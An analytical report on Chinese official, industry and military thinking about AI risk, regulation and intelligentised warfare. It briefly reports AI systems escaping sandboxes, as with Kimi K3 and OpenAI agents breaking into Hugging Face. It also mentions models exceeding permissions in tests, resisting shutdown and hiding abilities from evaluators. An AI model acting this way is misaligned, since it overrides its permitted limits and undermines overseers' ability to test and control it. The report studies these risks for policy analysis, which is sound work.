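Yang and Qing Yuan could both be right. A system doesn't have to be conscious to resist shutdown, as the cases in version 3.0 illustrate, and Yang's remark about machines replacing people may be aimed at fears about jobs. But an official who read only Yang would think the Party regards talk of AI takeover as confused, while Qing Yuan's essay would give the opposite impression. The two essays are decent evidence that Party editors now consider human extinction a respectable subject, but poor evidence that the leadership has settled on a view of it.

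### Which risks come first?

No official document ranks all these dangers by importance, so readers have to infer a ranking, and their ranking depends on what they look at.

Binding law shows most clearly which AI risks concern Chinese officials. Sheehan and Singer write that China's binding AI regulations so far have aimed mainly to control politically sensitive content, with data privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. They don't expect this to change. TC260's standards for labelling AI-generated content were among the first to take effect after version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Chinese model evaluations reflect the same concern. Concordia AI's newsletter reports CAICT's finding that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise extreme risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones mostly test whether a model complies with Chinese laws, policies and values.

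Ranking risks by the space they take up in the framework gives a somewhat different answer. Version 3.0 lists risks over about eleven pages of Chinese text, roughly six of which cover misuse and other problems that arise in use. Jobs, the environment, social effects and AI that escapes human control share about two pages. Among the inherent risks, data has the most entries, with seven out of seventeen on matters such as careless labelling and stolen personal information, while supply chains have one. But page counts favour risks with many small parts, since listing the ways a company can mishandle data takes more lines than saying that AI might get out of control.

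Publicity about the framework covers a third set of risks. In CCTV's report on version 3.0, made for a general audience, officials discuss polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and personal information. The report doesn't mention self-improvement or models that resist shutdown. Most company managers will have learned about the framework from reports like this one, and few will have read the preface closely.

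The closest thing to an explicit ranking is a 58-page report that CAICT published in November 2025, which Concordia AI's newsletter summarises. CAICT rates each risk by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology involved. Severe harms that are likely and already visible come first. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries are medium priority because they happen often but do limited damage. Loss of control over AGI is "medium-low" because it would be extremely severe but isn't likely soon, though CAICT still calls for long-term monitoring and technical preparation for it.

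A Western forecaster would probably object to how CAICT's ranking treats small probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data leak is certain to happen this year and would harm ten thousand people, while loss of control has one chance in ten thousand and would harm a billion. The expected number of victims is 10,000 for the leak and 100,000 for loss of control, so loss of control should rank first. If its chance is one in a million, its expected number of victims falls to 1,000 and CAICT's order is right. The ranking therefore depends on exactly how unlikely loss of control is, and a label such as "low" is too imprecise to settle it.

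CAICT's method makes more sense for deciding what inspectors should do this year than for deciding what to prepare for. Its rating is also a year old. CAICT rated loss of control lower partly because the technology was immature, but eleven months later Hu, at the same think tank, described models that had exceeded their permissions and attacked real systems in CAICT's own tests. Hu's article doesn't revise the ranking, but if CAICT applied the same method to these results, loss of control should move up.

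Western lists of extreme risks are much shorter. The testing organisation METR wrote a sample safety framework for an imaginary AI developer, drawing mainly on a draft of the European Union's code of practice. It names four unacceptable risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. All four have some counterpart on TC260's list. The closest match for harmful manipulation is a 2024 entry on "cognitive warfare" that includes interference in other countries' affairs. TC260's list also includes two dozen less extreme problems, as well as political content and the chip supply.

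The comparison slightly favors METR's list because the two documents have different purposes. METR wrote for a single company that wants to avoid a catastrophe, while TC260 wrote for everyone in China who builds, sells or uses AI. Sheehan and Singer liken the Chinese framework to the AI Risk Management Framework of America's standards agency, which is also voluntary. The passages on catastrophe are a better comparison for a forecaster who wants to know how much Chinese officials worry about it. In those passages the two lists are close, though the Chinese remedies have mostly been less substantial. The comparison doesn't show whether laboratories and regulators in China act on the warnings.

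"Control" may also mean something different in the two lists. Puel (2026) argues in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. Sheehan and Singer similarly write that AI escaping human control would also escape the Party's control. On this view, a chatbot that gives forbidden answers and an agent that ignores an order to stop are troubling for similar reasons, and it is not a coincidence that the same regulator oversees the work on both.

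Chinese officials are already used to thinking of software as something that may disobey, which could make them quicker than officials elsewhere to take runaway AI seriously. It could also lead them to spend most of their effort on keeping models away from sensitive topics, even though a model can learn to avoid all of them and still hide its abilities in a test.

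## Do Chinese laboratories and regulators act on the warnings?

What people in China do about severe AI risks is better evidence of concern than what they write. Anyone can write that AI might escape human control, but testing a model for dangerous abilities takes staff and scarce chips, and a company that holds back a release loses customers.

### Who does the safety research?

The most detailed Chinese scheme for severe AI risks is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework ("frontier" means the most capable AI of the day). The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, published it in July 2025 for developers to adopt. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Developers set two thresholds for each danger. The yellow line is an early warning, and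 as a model approaches it, the developer adds protections and oversight before going further. The red line marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it can halt development or release.

In biology, one red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Testers can check how close a model is to this line with WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about knowledge useful for biological weapons, and LAB-Bench, which measures skill at biology research. Developers should also predict a model's abilities before building it and monitor it after release.

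The laboratory then applied the scheme to leading models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which covers seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. For each danger, its researchers considered where people would deploy the model, who or what might cause the harm, and which abilities would make it possible. They put every recent model in the green zone (routine use) or the yellow zone (stronger safeguards and controlled release), and none in the red zone.

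That result is now well over a year old, and the laboratory helped to set the lines it was testing against. Concordia AI's later monitoring is less reassuring. It gives models a risk index in each of four areas. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the highest index rose in a year by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control. The indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout, while those for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and later fell in at least some areas.

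According to headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse were improving in May 2026, but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, Concordia AI announced that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform in July, so some of the increase may come from changes in the tests.

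Government researchers have tested Chinese models too. In November 2025 CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, reported on fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen. According to Zhang and colleagues, CAICT rated two of them high-risk, and one of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, was bleaker, saying most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. If the ministry had only wanted to look responsible, it could have skipped the test or left the country's best-known developers unnamed.

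China also has a body that calls itself the country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States, the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its history from its launch in February 2025. The association's members include CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and its phone number and address are at Tsinghua University. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council.

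The British and American institutes test models, while the Chinese association, at least in mid-2025, mainly represented China abroad and advised the government. Singer and colleagues think its experts are sincerely worried about catastrophe, and that the government backs them mostly because it wants a seat in international discussions.

A less publicized appointment may matter more within China. TC260, the committee that writes the Safety Governance Framework, has set up an AI safety group chaired by Zhou Bowen, the Shanghai laboratory's director. At its first meeting, on 31 March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The priorities TC260 published four days later included agents, guardrails, humanlike chat services and data protection, which mostly concern products already in use. But Zhou, whose laboratory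 drew the red lines, now has a say in what the standards contain.

### What do companies do before a release?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI and seventeen other companies promised to set limits on severe risk and to publish how they would keep to them. Zhang and colleagues report that none of the three has published such a framework, though eight of the twenty signatories in total had not done so.

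Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Baidu and ByteDance, signed a safety pledge in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. An update in July 2025 extended the pledge to cover the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed. But Concordia AI surveyed thirteen Chinese developers and found that only three had published any results of risk tests.

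The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller safety frameworks than their Chinese counterparts, but finds that these have "weak teeth". In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards proved inadequate. A framework still gives outsiders something to hold a company to, and most Chinese developers haven't offered one.

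Laboratories may test their models without publishing the results. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills but hasn't disclosed the results, so outsiders can't tell whether it found any problems.

Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai, has done more in public. On 14 August 2026 it warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks and spent the delay testing it with vetted security partners. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, and keep that requirement in place, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

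Zhipu's two-week delay gave defenders time to find and patch some flaws before attackers got the model. Zhipu chose to wait at a real disadvantage to itself, but users can remove an open model's safeguards, so the delay postponed the danger more than it reduced it.

Moonshot moved faster, unveiling Kimi K3 on 17 July with plans to release the full weights within ten days, according to Scientific American. In August, The Straits Times reports, the model got round a British AI Security Institute sandbox, a sealed testing environment meant to stop a system from reaching anything outside. By late October Concordia AI reported that Kimi was giving less help with cyberattacks and that ByteDance had set up a new safety department. There is less public information about Alibaba, and less still about Tencent.

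People interviewed at the World AI Conference in July for the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) gave a less generous explanation, that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance and not as a research priority of their own. Several added that American chip restrictions leave the laboratories with less computing power for testing. That claim is convenient for them but plausible, since a company short of chips will probably cut tests before it cuts training.

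### Open weights

Chinese developers defend open weights partly on safety grounds, because security teams can inspect an open model, modify it and run it on their own machines. Their best example is from July, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful.

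Officials have so far accepted the argument, or at least its consequences. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from their inaction that they didn't see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. But in July the Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss curbing overseas access to their best models, and the options included barring public releases, according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank. New export controls on AI followed in the autumn, though Concordia AI judged that they did not mean the end of open weights.

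There isn't enough evidence to count these talks as a safety measure. A ministry worried about criminals would want to limit access inside China as well. Limits on foreigners alone look more like an attempt to keep valuable technology at home.

### Too far behind to see the danger?

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for developers to coordinate and slow down work on the most advanced models. Five days later a journalist asked Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, about the call. Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026) reports his reply that Chinese AI might not yet be strong enough to encounter the risks the Americans were describing, so Chinese developers might need to "speed up their pace" until they could feel those risks too. In the fuller Chinese account, IT之家's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发”* (2026), Xu also said that perhaps only the American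 companies know how complex their own models are, and that developers have to balance progress against risk.

This plan would speed up development before anyone knows whether the safeguards work. It may still accurately describe how Chinese executives think, and Stan (2026), in *'Speed up their pace'*, reports that an Oxford researcher agrees with the premise. Xu isn't neutral, though, because Huawei sells the chips that faster development would require.

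The premise is also becoming less true. Kimi K3 had escaped its sandbox a month before Xu spoke, and Zhipu had delayed GLM-5.3. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that a DeepSeek paper, which lists the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as a co-author, warns that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy". DeepSeek trains such systems, so this warning is closer to a first-hand report than Xu's remark was, though it falls well short of a call to slow down.

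Xu's argument suggests a testable prediction. If Chinese companies worry about severe risks only when their own models show those risks, their safety work should grow as they catch up, some months behind the Americans. The changes at Zhipu, ByteDance and Moonshot between August and October fit that pattern, though three cases in one alarming period aren't many.

### What does the law require?

China has regulated AI earlier and in more detail than most countries. A company that offers generative AI to the public must follow the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the internet regulator issued in 2023. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must register the model and pass a security assessment before launch. The company must show that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects people's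 rights and is reasonably reliable.

GB/T 45654, a technical standard from April 2025, sets out how to pass. The company first keeps records showing that its training data and labelling followed the rules and that it has a plan for monitoring the service. Then it tests the model against 31 listed risks, in areas such as content, discrimination and commercial fairness. Formally, the standard is only a recommendation, but Zhang and colleagues treat both steps as conditions for offering a model to the public.

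In an earlier draft from February 2024, TC260 told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, and it named models that copy themselves, write malware or help to make biological or chemical weapons. The final standard does not give those dangers their own category among its main areas, and its detailed tests cover other things. Meanwhile, Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research showing that drafters increasingly build political requirements into technical standards for generative AI.

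The other binding rules also concern consumer products. Companies must label AI-generated content, and in April 2026 the internet regulator penalised three services, including the video editor CapCut, for breaking the labelling rules, according to the news digest Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI* (2026). A rule on AI companions bans virtual partners and family members for minors. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the drafters removed requirements from the final version that companies would have struggled to meet at scale.

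Chinese legislators added AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, including language on monitoring and assessing its risks, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found no new legal requirement in the amendment.

The rules on AI agents come closest to addressing the warnings about control. In May 2026 the internet regulator and other bodies issued guidelines under which developers should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Users are to keep the final decision, and the guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the dangers. Chinese standards allow developers to hire outside assessors but don't require it.

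Companies also aren't required to regularly attack their own models to find out how they fail, a practice called red-teaming. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at China University of Political Science and Law, says the system mainly depends on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers" and prompt reports to the government, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. By contrast, the government requires chatbots to pass a test before they discuss politics.

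### How evenly do regulators enforce the rules?

Regulators can act fast without a new law, as they did in early 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that had spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. In February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that attackers or faulty settings could lead the agent to act without permission. In March the national computer emergency team warned that it might misread an instruction and delete emails or important production data. Central regulators then restricted it at state-owned companies and government agencies. TC260 later issued a draft guide covering its use from installation to removal.

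Those orders covered organisations that the state already controls. Private users got advice.

Enforcement has other gaps. The 2023 measures apply to services for the public, so a company can build and use a powerful model internally without registering it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a Chinese developer whose agents did the same might not yet have had to register the model. Chinese rules also contain exemptions for open-source models, according to a paper in *Science* with co-authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba that Zhang and colleagues cite. No single office is in charge of frontier AI. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists the internet regulator, the planning agency, the military and several ministries as sharing authority over it.

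### Planning for an AI emergency

Emergency planning is a more promising route, because Chinese officials already know how to do it. In February 2025 the Party and the State Council issued a new National Emergency Response Plan that lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers that need broad monitoring and prevention. China's Emergency Response Law divides disaster response into four phases, and in September 2025 TC260 published a guide that applies those phases to generative AI.

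Suppose a chatbot company discovers that criminals have planted a backdoor in its model. Under the guide, the company would go through these steps:

1. **Prevention and preparedness.** Before anything happens, the company writes its response plan and sets aside staff and money.
2. **Monitoring and early warning.** Automated tools watch what goes into the model and what comes out, and raise an alarm.
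3. **Response and rescue.** The company places the incident in one of ten categories and one of four levels of severity, then contains it.
4. **Recovery and reconstruction.** The company reviews what went wrong and changes its plan.

The guide is advisory and leaves most of the work to the company. Regulators' strongest power comes from the 2023 measures, which let them order a provider to fix a breach, and suspend the service if the provider refuses or the breach is serious. This works for a chatbot on a company's own servers but has no effect on downloaded weights.

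The guide's drafters did not have catastrophe in mind either, and Concordia AI found only a brief reference to frontier risks in it. Zhang and colleagues want to fill the gap with frontier safety policies. In such a policy, a developer states in advance which abilities would make its model dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if it finds them. For example, a company might promise to restrict access to any model that can hack into a bank without human help, and to stop its release if the restrictions fail. Zhang and colleagues would make registration depend on having such a policy and on passing tests for catastrophic risks, perhaps the Shanghai laboratory's. If a developer lost control of a model, cloud companies would look for rogue copies and cut off their computing power.

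They define a catastrophe as at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage, which matches the top tier of China's disaster relief plan. Putting AI on the same scale as floods is a clever way to persuade Chinese officials, who would be extending a system they already run and wouldn't need to believe in superintelligence.

The proposal has weaknesses, some of which it acknowledges. A threshold only catches dangers that someone has thought of and can measure. Companies that test themselves may report too little, while rigid official tests may measure the wrong things. Models that hide their abilities would defeat both kinds of test. Even so, a developer that must write down its limits in advance will find it harder to justify ignoring them at launch.

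### The promised AI law

China has no general AI law. The State Council included one in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans. In March 2026 the justice minister promised faster work on AI legislation, and the planning agency, the NDRC, did the same on 31 July, as Sina reported.

On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's innovation department, said the government would speed up "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Separate rules would cover data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. Wang also promised safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of an AI system.

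Phoenix's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) adds that companies would get transition periods and sandboxes by industry, and that developers and operators would have to manage risks better and disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Sina Finance reports that Wang cited the year's AI security incidents as evidence that no country could handle the problem alone, and said that a Chinese model had helped deal with one incident abroad. Wang was probably referring to the use of GLM-5.2 at Hugging Face.

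Forecasters should discount the phrase "speed up" because it follows three years of similar promises, the NDRC doesn't pass laws, and Wang gave no date. The disclosure duty would still be a real change, since most Chinese developers publish no risk tests. Life-cycle standards could also cover models that a company has built but not released, though Chinese standards are often only recommended. The table shows the stage each warning had reached by early December 2026.

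| Warning | Binding duty | Voluntary or advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content, discrimination | Registration, security assessment, labelling | Detailed tests in GB/T 45654 |
| Harm to children from AI companions | Ban on virtual partners and family members for minors | |
| Agents acting beyond their permissions | Limits on OpenClaw in state bodies | May 2026 guidelines; TC260 guides; pledges by 13 companies |
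| Cyberattacks with AI | General cybersecurity duties | CAICT's tests; Zhipu's delayed release |
| Biological and chemical weapons | No required test of a model's abilities | Shanghai thresholds; TC260's framework |
| Loss of control, self-improvement | No required test or threshold | Shanghai thresholds; a brief reference in the emergency guide |

Chinese regulators have imposed duties mostly where they already faced a problem and had an agency used to policing it. Warnings about catastrophe have led to research, pledges and one two-week delay. Officials may still be sincere about catastrophic risk, since regulators in most countries write rules after accidents. But a Chinese company could currently train a model that helps to make a pathogen without breaking any specific AI rule, provided it kept the model off the public market.

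The text of the AI law will be the best evidence of whether the warnings lead to action. If the law makes registration depend on tests for dangerous abilities, or extends registration to models that companies use only internally, the warnings will have become legal requirements. The NDRC's emphasis on lighter burdens and transition periods suggests that companies will argue hard against both.

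## What do Chinese military and strategic writers expect?

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answer to the Party's Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. Officers call the kind of war they expect AI to bring *zhinenghua zhanzheng* (智能化战争), "intelligentised warfare". *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, RAND, 2026) describes it as the last of three stages. First an army acquires modern weapons in large numbers. Then it links them with information technology, which produces more data than people can handle. In the final stage, AI sorts the data, runs some of the weapons and helps commanders decide faster than the enemy.

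### How the term became official

China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligentised warfare as "on the horizon", according to Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the “New Era”*. In August 2020 the National Defense University revised its textbook for officers, *Science of Military Strategy*. The postscript, quoted in Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA’s Latest Strategy Textbook*, gives the shift towards intelligentised war as a reason for the new edition. Also in 2020, Xi made intelligentisation one of the steps towards a "world-class" military by the middle of the century.

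In October 2025 the Party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan called for faster progress on all three stages together. In March 2026, according to the state-run Global Times, military spokesman Zhang Xiaogang listed intelligentisation for the first time among the purposes of the year's extra defence spending.

Analysts disagree about how much of this is settled doctrine. Bassler and Noon (2021), in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, found that the PLA had neither an agreed definition of intelligentisation nor a formal plan for it. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, described a continuing debate. But Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, argues that doctrine had already turned decisively with the 2020 textbook.

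Both views can be partly right, because a textbook can settle the direction without settling how units should fight. Xi's speeches and the budget statement have made it very hard for an officer to argue against intelligentisation. However, Zhang Junshe, a military expert interviewed by the Global Times, said the PLA had only just begun to intelligentise, though it had basically finished mechanising and had made important progress with information technology.

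### What officers hope for

Individual officers write more freely about what AI will do. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, by the Japanese colonel Takagi (2025), reviews about 370 articles on military theory that the *PLA Daily*, the commission's newspaper, published in 2023. Of these, 132 discussed military AI. The most common use was command, in 40 articles, followed by unmanned weapons, in 27.

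Some of the writers expect AI to take over command in three phases:

1. AI improves a commander's own decisions, for example by finding similar battles in the past.
2. The commander gives guidance, and a language model drafts the plans for reconnaissance, firing and even the whole operation.
3. AI works through everything from planning to combat and dominates decisions on the battlefield.

One argument for the last phase is that AI had outscored 90 percent of people who took the American bar exam, so it could probably surpass most commanders too. That doesn't follow, because the bar exam doesn't test how well someone makes decisions while an enemy is trying to deceive them.

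Writers expect large groups of cheap unmanned weapons to share information and behave like a flock of birds, with no single machine in charge. Others want drones that wait in the deep sea and attack a stronger navy from below. They hope much of this will let forces act faster. Major General Zeng Haiqing, whom Wang and colleagues quote, describes "instant kills" by systems that shorten the time between seeing a target and acting.

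Other officers are more doubtful. Some wrote that only quantum computers could learn fast enough to keep up with a battle, and others that people will decide wars for the foreseeable future. Takagi concludes that the PLA knows the limits of AI well and is betting that new kinds of war will make them irrelevant. One writer compares these limits to the horse manure in London's streets, a problem that vanished when cars arrived. That hope is a fair reason to do research, but it is no basis for predicting when the new kinds of war will arrive.

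Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from 2018 to mid-2026. The newspaper's writers consistently say that machines may sort data and draft options, but a human commander must make the final decision and bear responsibility for it. The number of articles that explicitly say so rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The number mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so most of the increase reflects more writing about AI.

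The newspaper publishes nothing without official approval, so this line is closer to policy than any one officer's prediction is. The line conflicts with the third phase of AI command, which the newspaper also published.

### What the military tries to buy

Procurement records show where the PLA has moved from writing about AI to trying to buy it. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many were for decision-support systems, which gather information and suggest what to do. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances above 200 miles. Others were for tools to find American ships and submarines, interfere with satellite communications, or make and detect deepfakes.

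Most of the contracts were small and had short deadlines, often three to six months. This suggests the military was trying many things cheaply and expected some to fail. None of the requests was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues can't tell which projects produced anything that units now use, and their data leave out classified purchases.

Wang and colleagues looked for results in more than 100 articles from 2024 and the first half of 2025. They found reports of units using AI to manage supplies, and many articles on its use in education and simulated training. They found only conceptual discussion of faster combat decisions and groups of cooperating machines. Public evidence is therefore weakest for the applications that would matter most in the first hours of a war.

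The requests also show how much the PLA wants foreign chips. Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records for the data company WireScreen and found that restricted Nvidia chips kept appearing in them after each round of American export controls. The controls caused shortages and delays but didn't end access. According to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, PLA units and academies requested specific advanced models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half of the requests were for Nvidia's A100 and A800.

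Nvidia responds in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls* that advanced AI systems usually need at least a hundred thousand chips, far more than the records show. This is a good argument against the idea that the PLA is training a leading model of its own. It matters less for a system that recognises ships in satellite pictures, which needs far fewer chips. The PLA can also use models that Chinese companies have already trained, and some requests named DeepSeek's models.

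### What officers worry about

The worries in this literature vary by source. Takagi found warnings in the 2023 theory articles that unmanned weapons might escape control or strike first by accident, and that fighting might move too fast for politicians to direct. Wang and colleagues, reading mostly technical journals from the next year and a half, found little about escalation or uncontrolled AI.

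The two findings don't really conflict, because an engineer writing for *Tactical Missile Technology* has less reason to discuss accidental war than a theorist writing in a newspaper. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the PLA may keep such discussion in classified journals or leave it to civilians.

When Chinese officers discuss instability in public, some see the United States as its source. Shi Haiming of the National University of Defense Technology and colleagues warned in 2024 that autonomous weapons would make a "hegemonic country" more willing to intervene abroad, because it would have less to lose. This is a serious argument, and it applies to any army with such weapons, including China's.

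In the November 2026 essay on 求是网, the website of the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, Qing Yuan writes more generally that intelligent command systems compress the decision cycle and that misjudgements by algorithms can very easily make a conflict escalate fast. The shorter cycle makes these misjudgements more dangerous because officers have less time to catch them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a warning system wrongly reports one attack a year. If officers have an hour to check and catch 99 of every 100 mistakes, one false alarm gets through per century on average. If they have a minute and catch half, one gets through every two years, even though the software makes no more mistakes than before.

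Bad data would cause more false alarms as well. Chinese researchers complain that they have too little real data from air combat and under water. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* had already collected Chinese experts' accounts of such obstacles from 59 articles published between 2020 and 2022. Officers also fear that an enemy will feed their systems fake signals, maps and videos. Even without enemy deception, commanders may end up in "information cocoons", seeing only the explanations the software offers.

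Lim identifies the removal of senior officers as a source of bad data, but the newspaper's writers never connect it with AI. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. By August only two of the commission's seven members remained, Xi and a career discipline inspector. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to report that their units are ready even when they are not. Decision-support software that relies on those reports would repeat the exaggeration, though a system that tracks submarines by sonar would be much less affected.

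The leadership knows about part of this problem. Disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025 warn against "fabricated training results". Lim can't tell whether officers have failed to see the link between such results and AI or can't publish it because that would mean blaming Xi's campaign.

The purges also matter for the commander's final say. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA wants decision-support systems partly because it distrusts its officers' judgement. If so, the PLA is telling commanders they are irreplaceable while buying software to make up for their weaknesses. The human control the newspaper promises means much less if commanders have learned to do what the software suggests.

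### China's position at the United Nations

The Straits Times reports that in September 2026 Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative to the United Nations, urged governments to approach military AI cautiously to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race. This appeal commits China to very little, because caution is compatible with every purchase described above.

Qing Yuan's essay gives a better idea of what China would do about it. The essay complains that international law can't easily restrain autonomous weapons and has no clear rules on who is guilty of war crimes involving them. But it advises starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and holding a long-term dialogue on autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan attributes the lack of cooperation on military AI to falling trust between the great powers, which the essay blames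 on certain unnamed countries.

Probasco and colleagues also think binding agreements on decision-support systems are unlikely, though they wrote before Trump and Xi spoke of "joint guardrails" in November. They favour talks on technical standards and norms for these systems. Given the Chinese preference for starting with easy subjects, those talks would come near the end.

### Do strategists expect a decisive lead?

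The military writers do hope for a large advantage. Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, wants intelligentisation to open a "generational gap" with the armed forces of developed countries. The gap would come from improving weapons, data and command over decades. The race assumption rests on a different idea, that a single AGI project could give its owner a lead no one else could close.

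Civilian strategists at state-linked institutes are harder to sum up. Li Yan directs a technology and cyber security institute at one of them, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations. In the first issue of a journal from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (June 2026), Li called AI a "comprehensive strategic engine" that drives competition between great powers and changes the nature of war. Li notes that armies have already used it systematically in Ukraine and in the conflict with Iran, and recommends agreed risk thresholds, "red lines" and "small cooperation" that could lead to larger arrangements. Those proposals make much more sense if the competition will last a long time than if one side is about to win it outright.

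Chinese officials view American AI with more suspicion, but their fears also concern hacking and weapons that exist now or soon will. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, wrote on 13 September 2026 that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. When Google loosened its limits on military AI, the PLA's social media commentators said the move "could pose immeasurable risks to the world" and warned the United States against "opening Pandora's box".

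This matters for a well-known American proposal. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the world is heading for "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a form of deterrence modelled on nuclear deterrence. In their account, no state would dare to make an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, because its rivals would sabotage the project. The sabotage could start with cyberattacks on data centres and extend to physical strikes on their power supply. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American think tank IAPS, restates the argument as a chain of claims, the first of which is about what China will expect.

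The Chinese texts give that first claim little support so far. A government would risk attacking another nuclear power's data centres only if it believed that superintelligence was close and that its owner could dominate everyone else. Qing Yuan does fear an intelligence explosion, but the danger described in the essay is AI turning against people, and the essay doesn't discuss sabotage. But officials planning sabotage wouldn't publish their reasons. China also seems to have some of the means. Probasco and colleagues cite the Volt Typhoon hacking campaign as a sign that China may be able to disrupt American infrastructure.

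The proposal looks more dangerous from the Chinese side. Two professors at the PLA's Army Engineering University, Kang and Li, worry that an enemy in wartime would attack the computing centres and power plants on which military AI depends. If American planners sabotaged a Chinese data centre to stop a superintelligence project, officers trained on such articles could easily take it for the start of a war.

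### What the military texts add to a forecast of war

CSET warns that high-level plans are a poor guide to what happens in practice, and recommends also reading what officers and the defence industry write. The civilian plans give forecasters adoption rates and industry sizes, while the military requests involve an opponent, usually the United States, and focus heavily on its ships and satellites.

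This material mainly adds a path to disaster that requires neither AGI nor a race to build it. The PLA has requested software that would, in some cases, collect news and social media and predict how political events will develop. In a crisis, an American statement meant to calm things down might first reach Chinese commanders as a machine-generated summary, mixed with deepfakes and with reports from officers afraid to admit problems. A forecaster who considers only runaway superintelligence, or who reads only AI Plus, would miss this risk.

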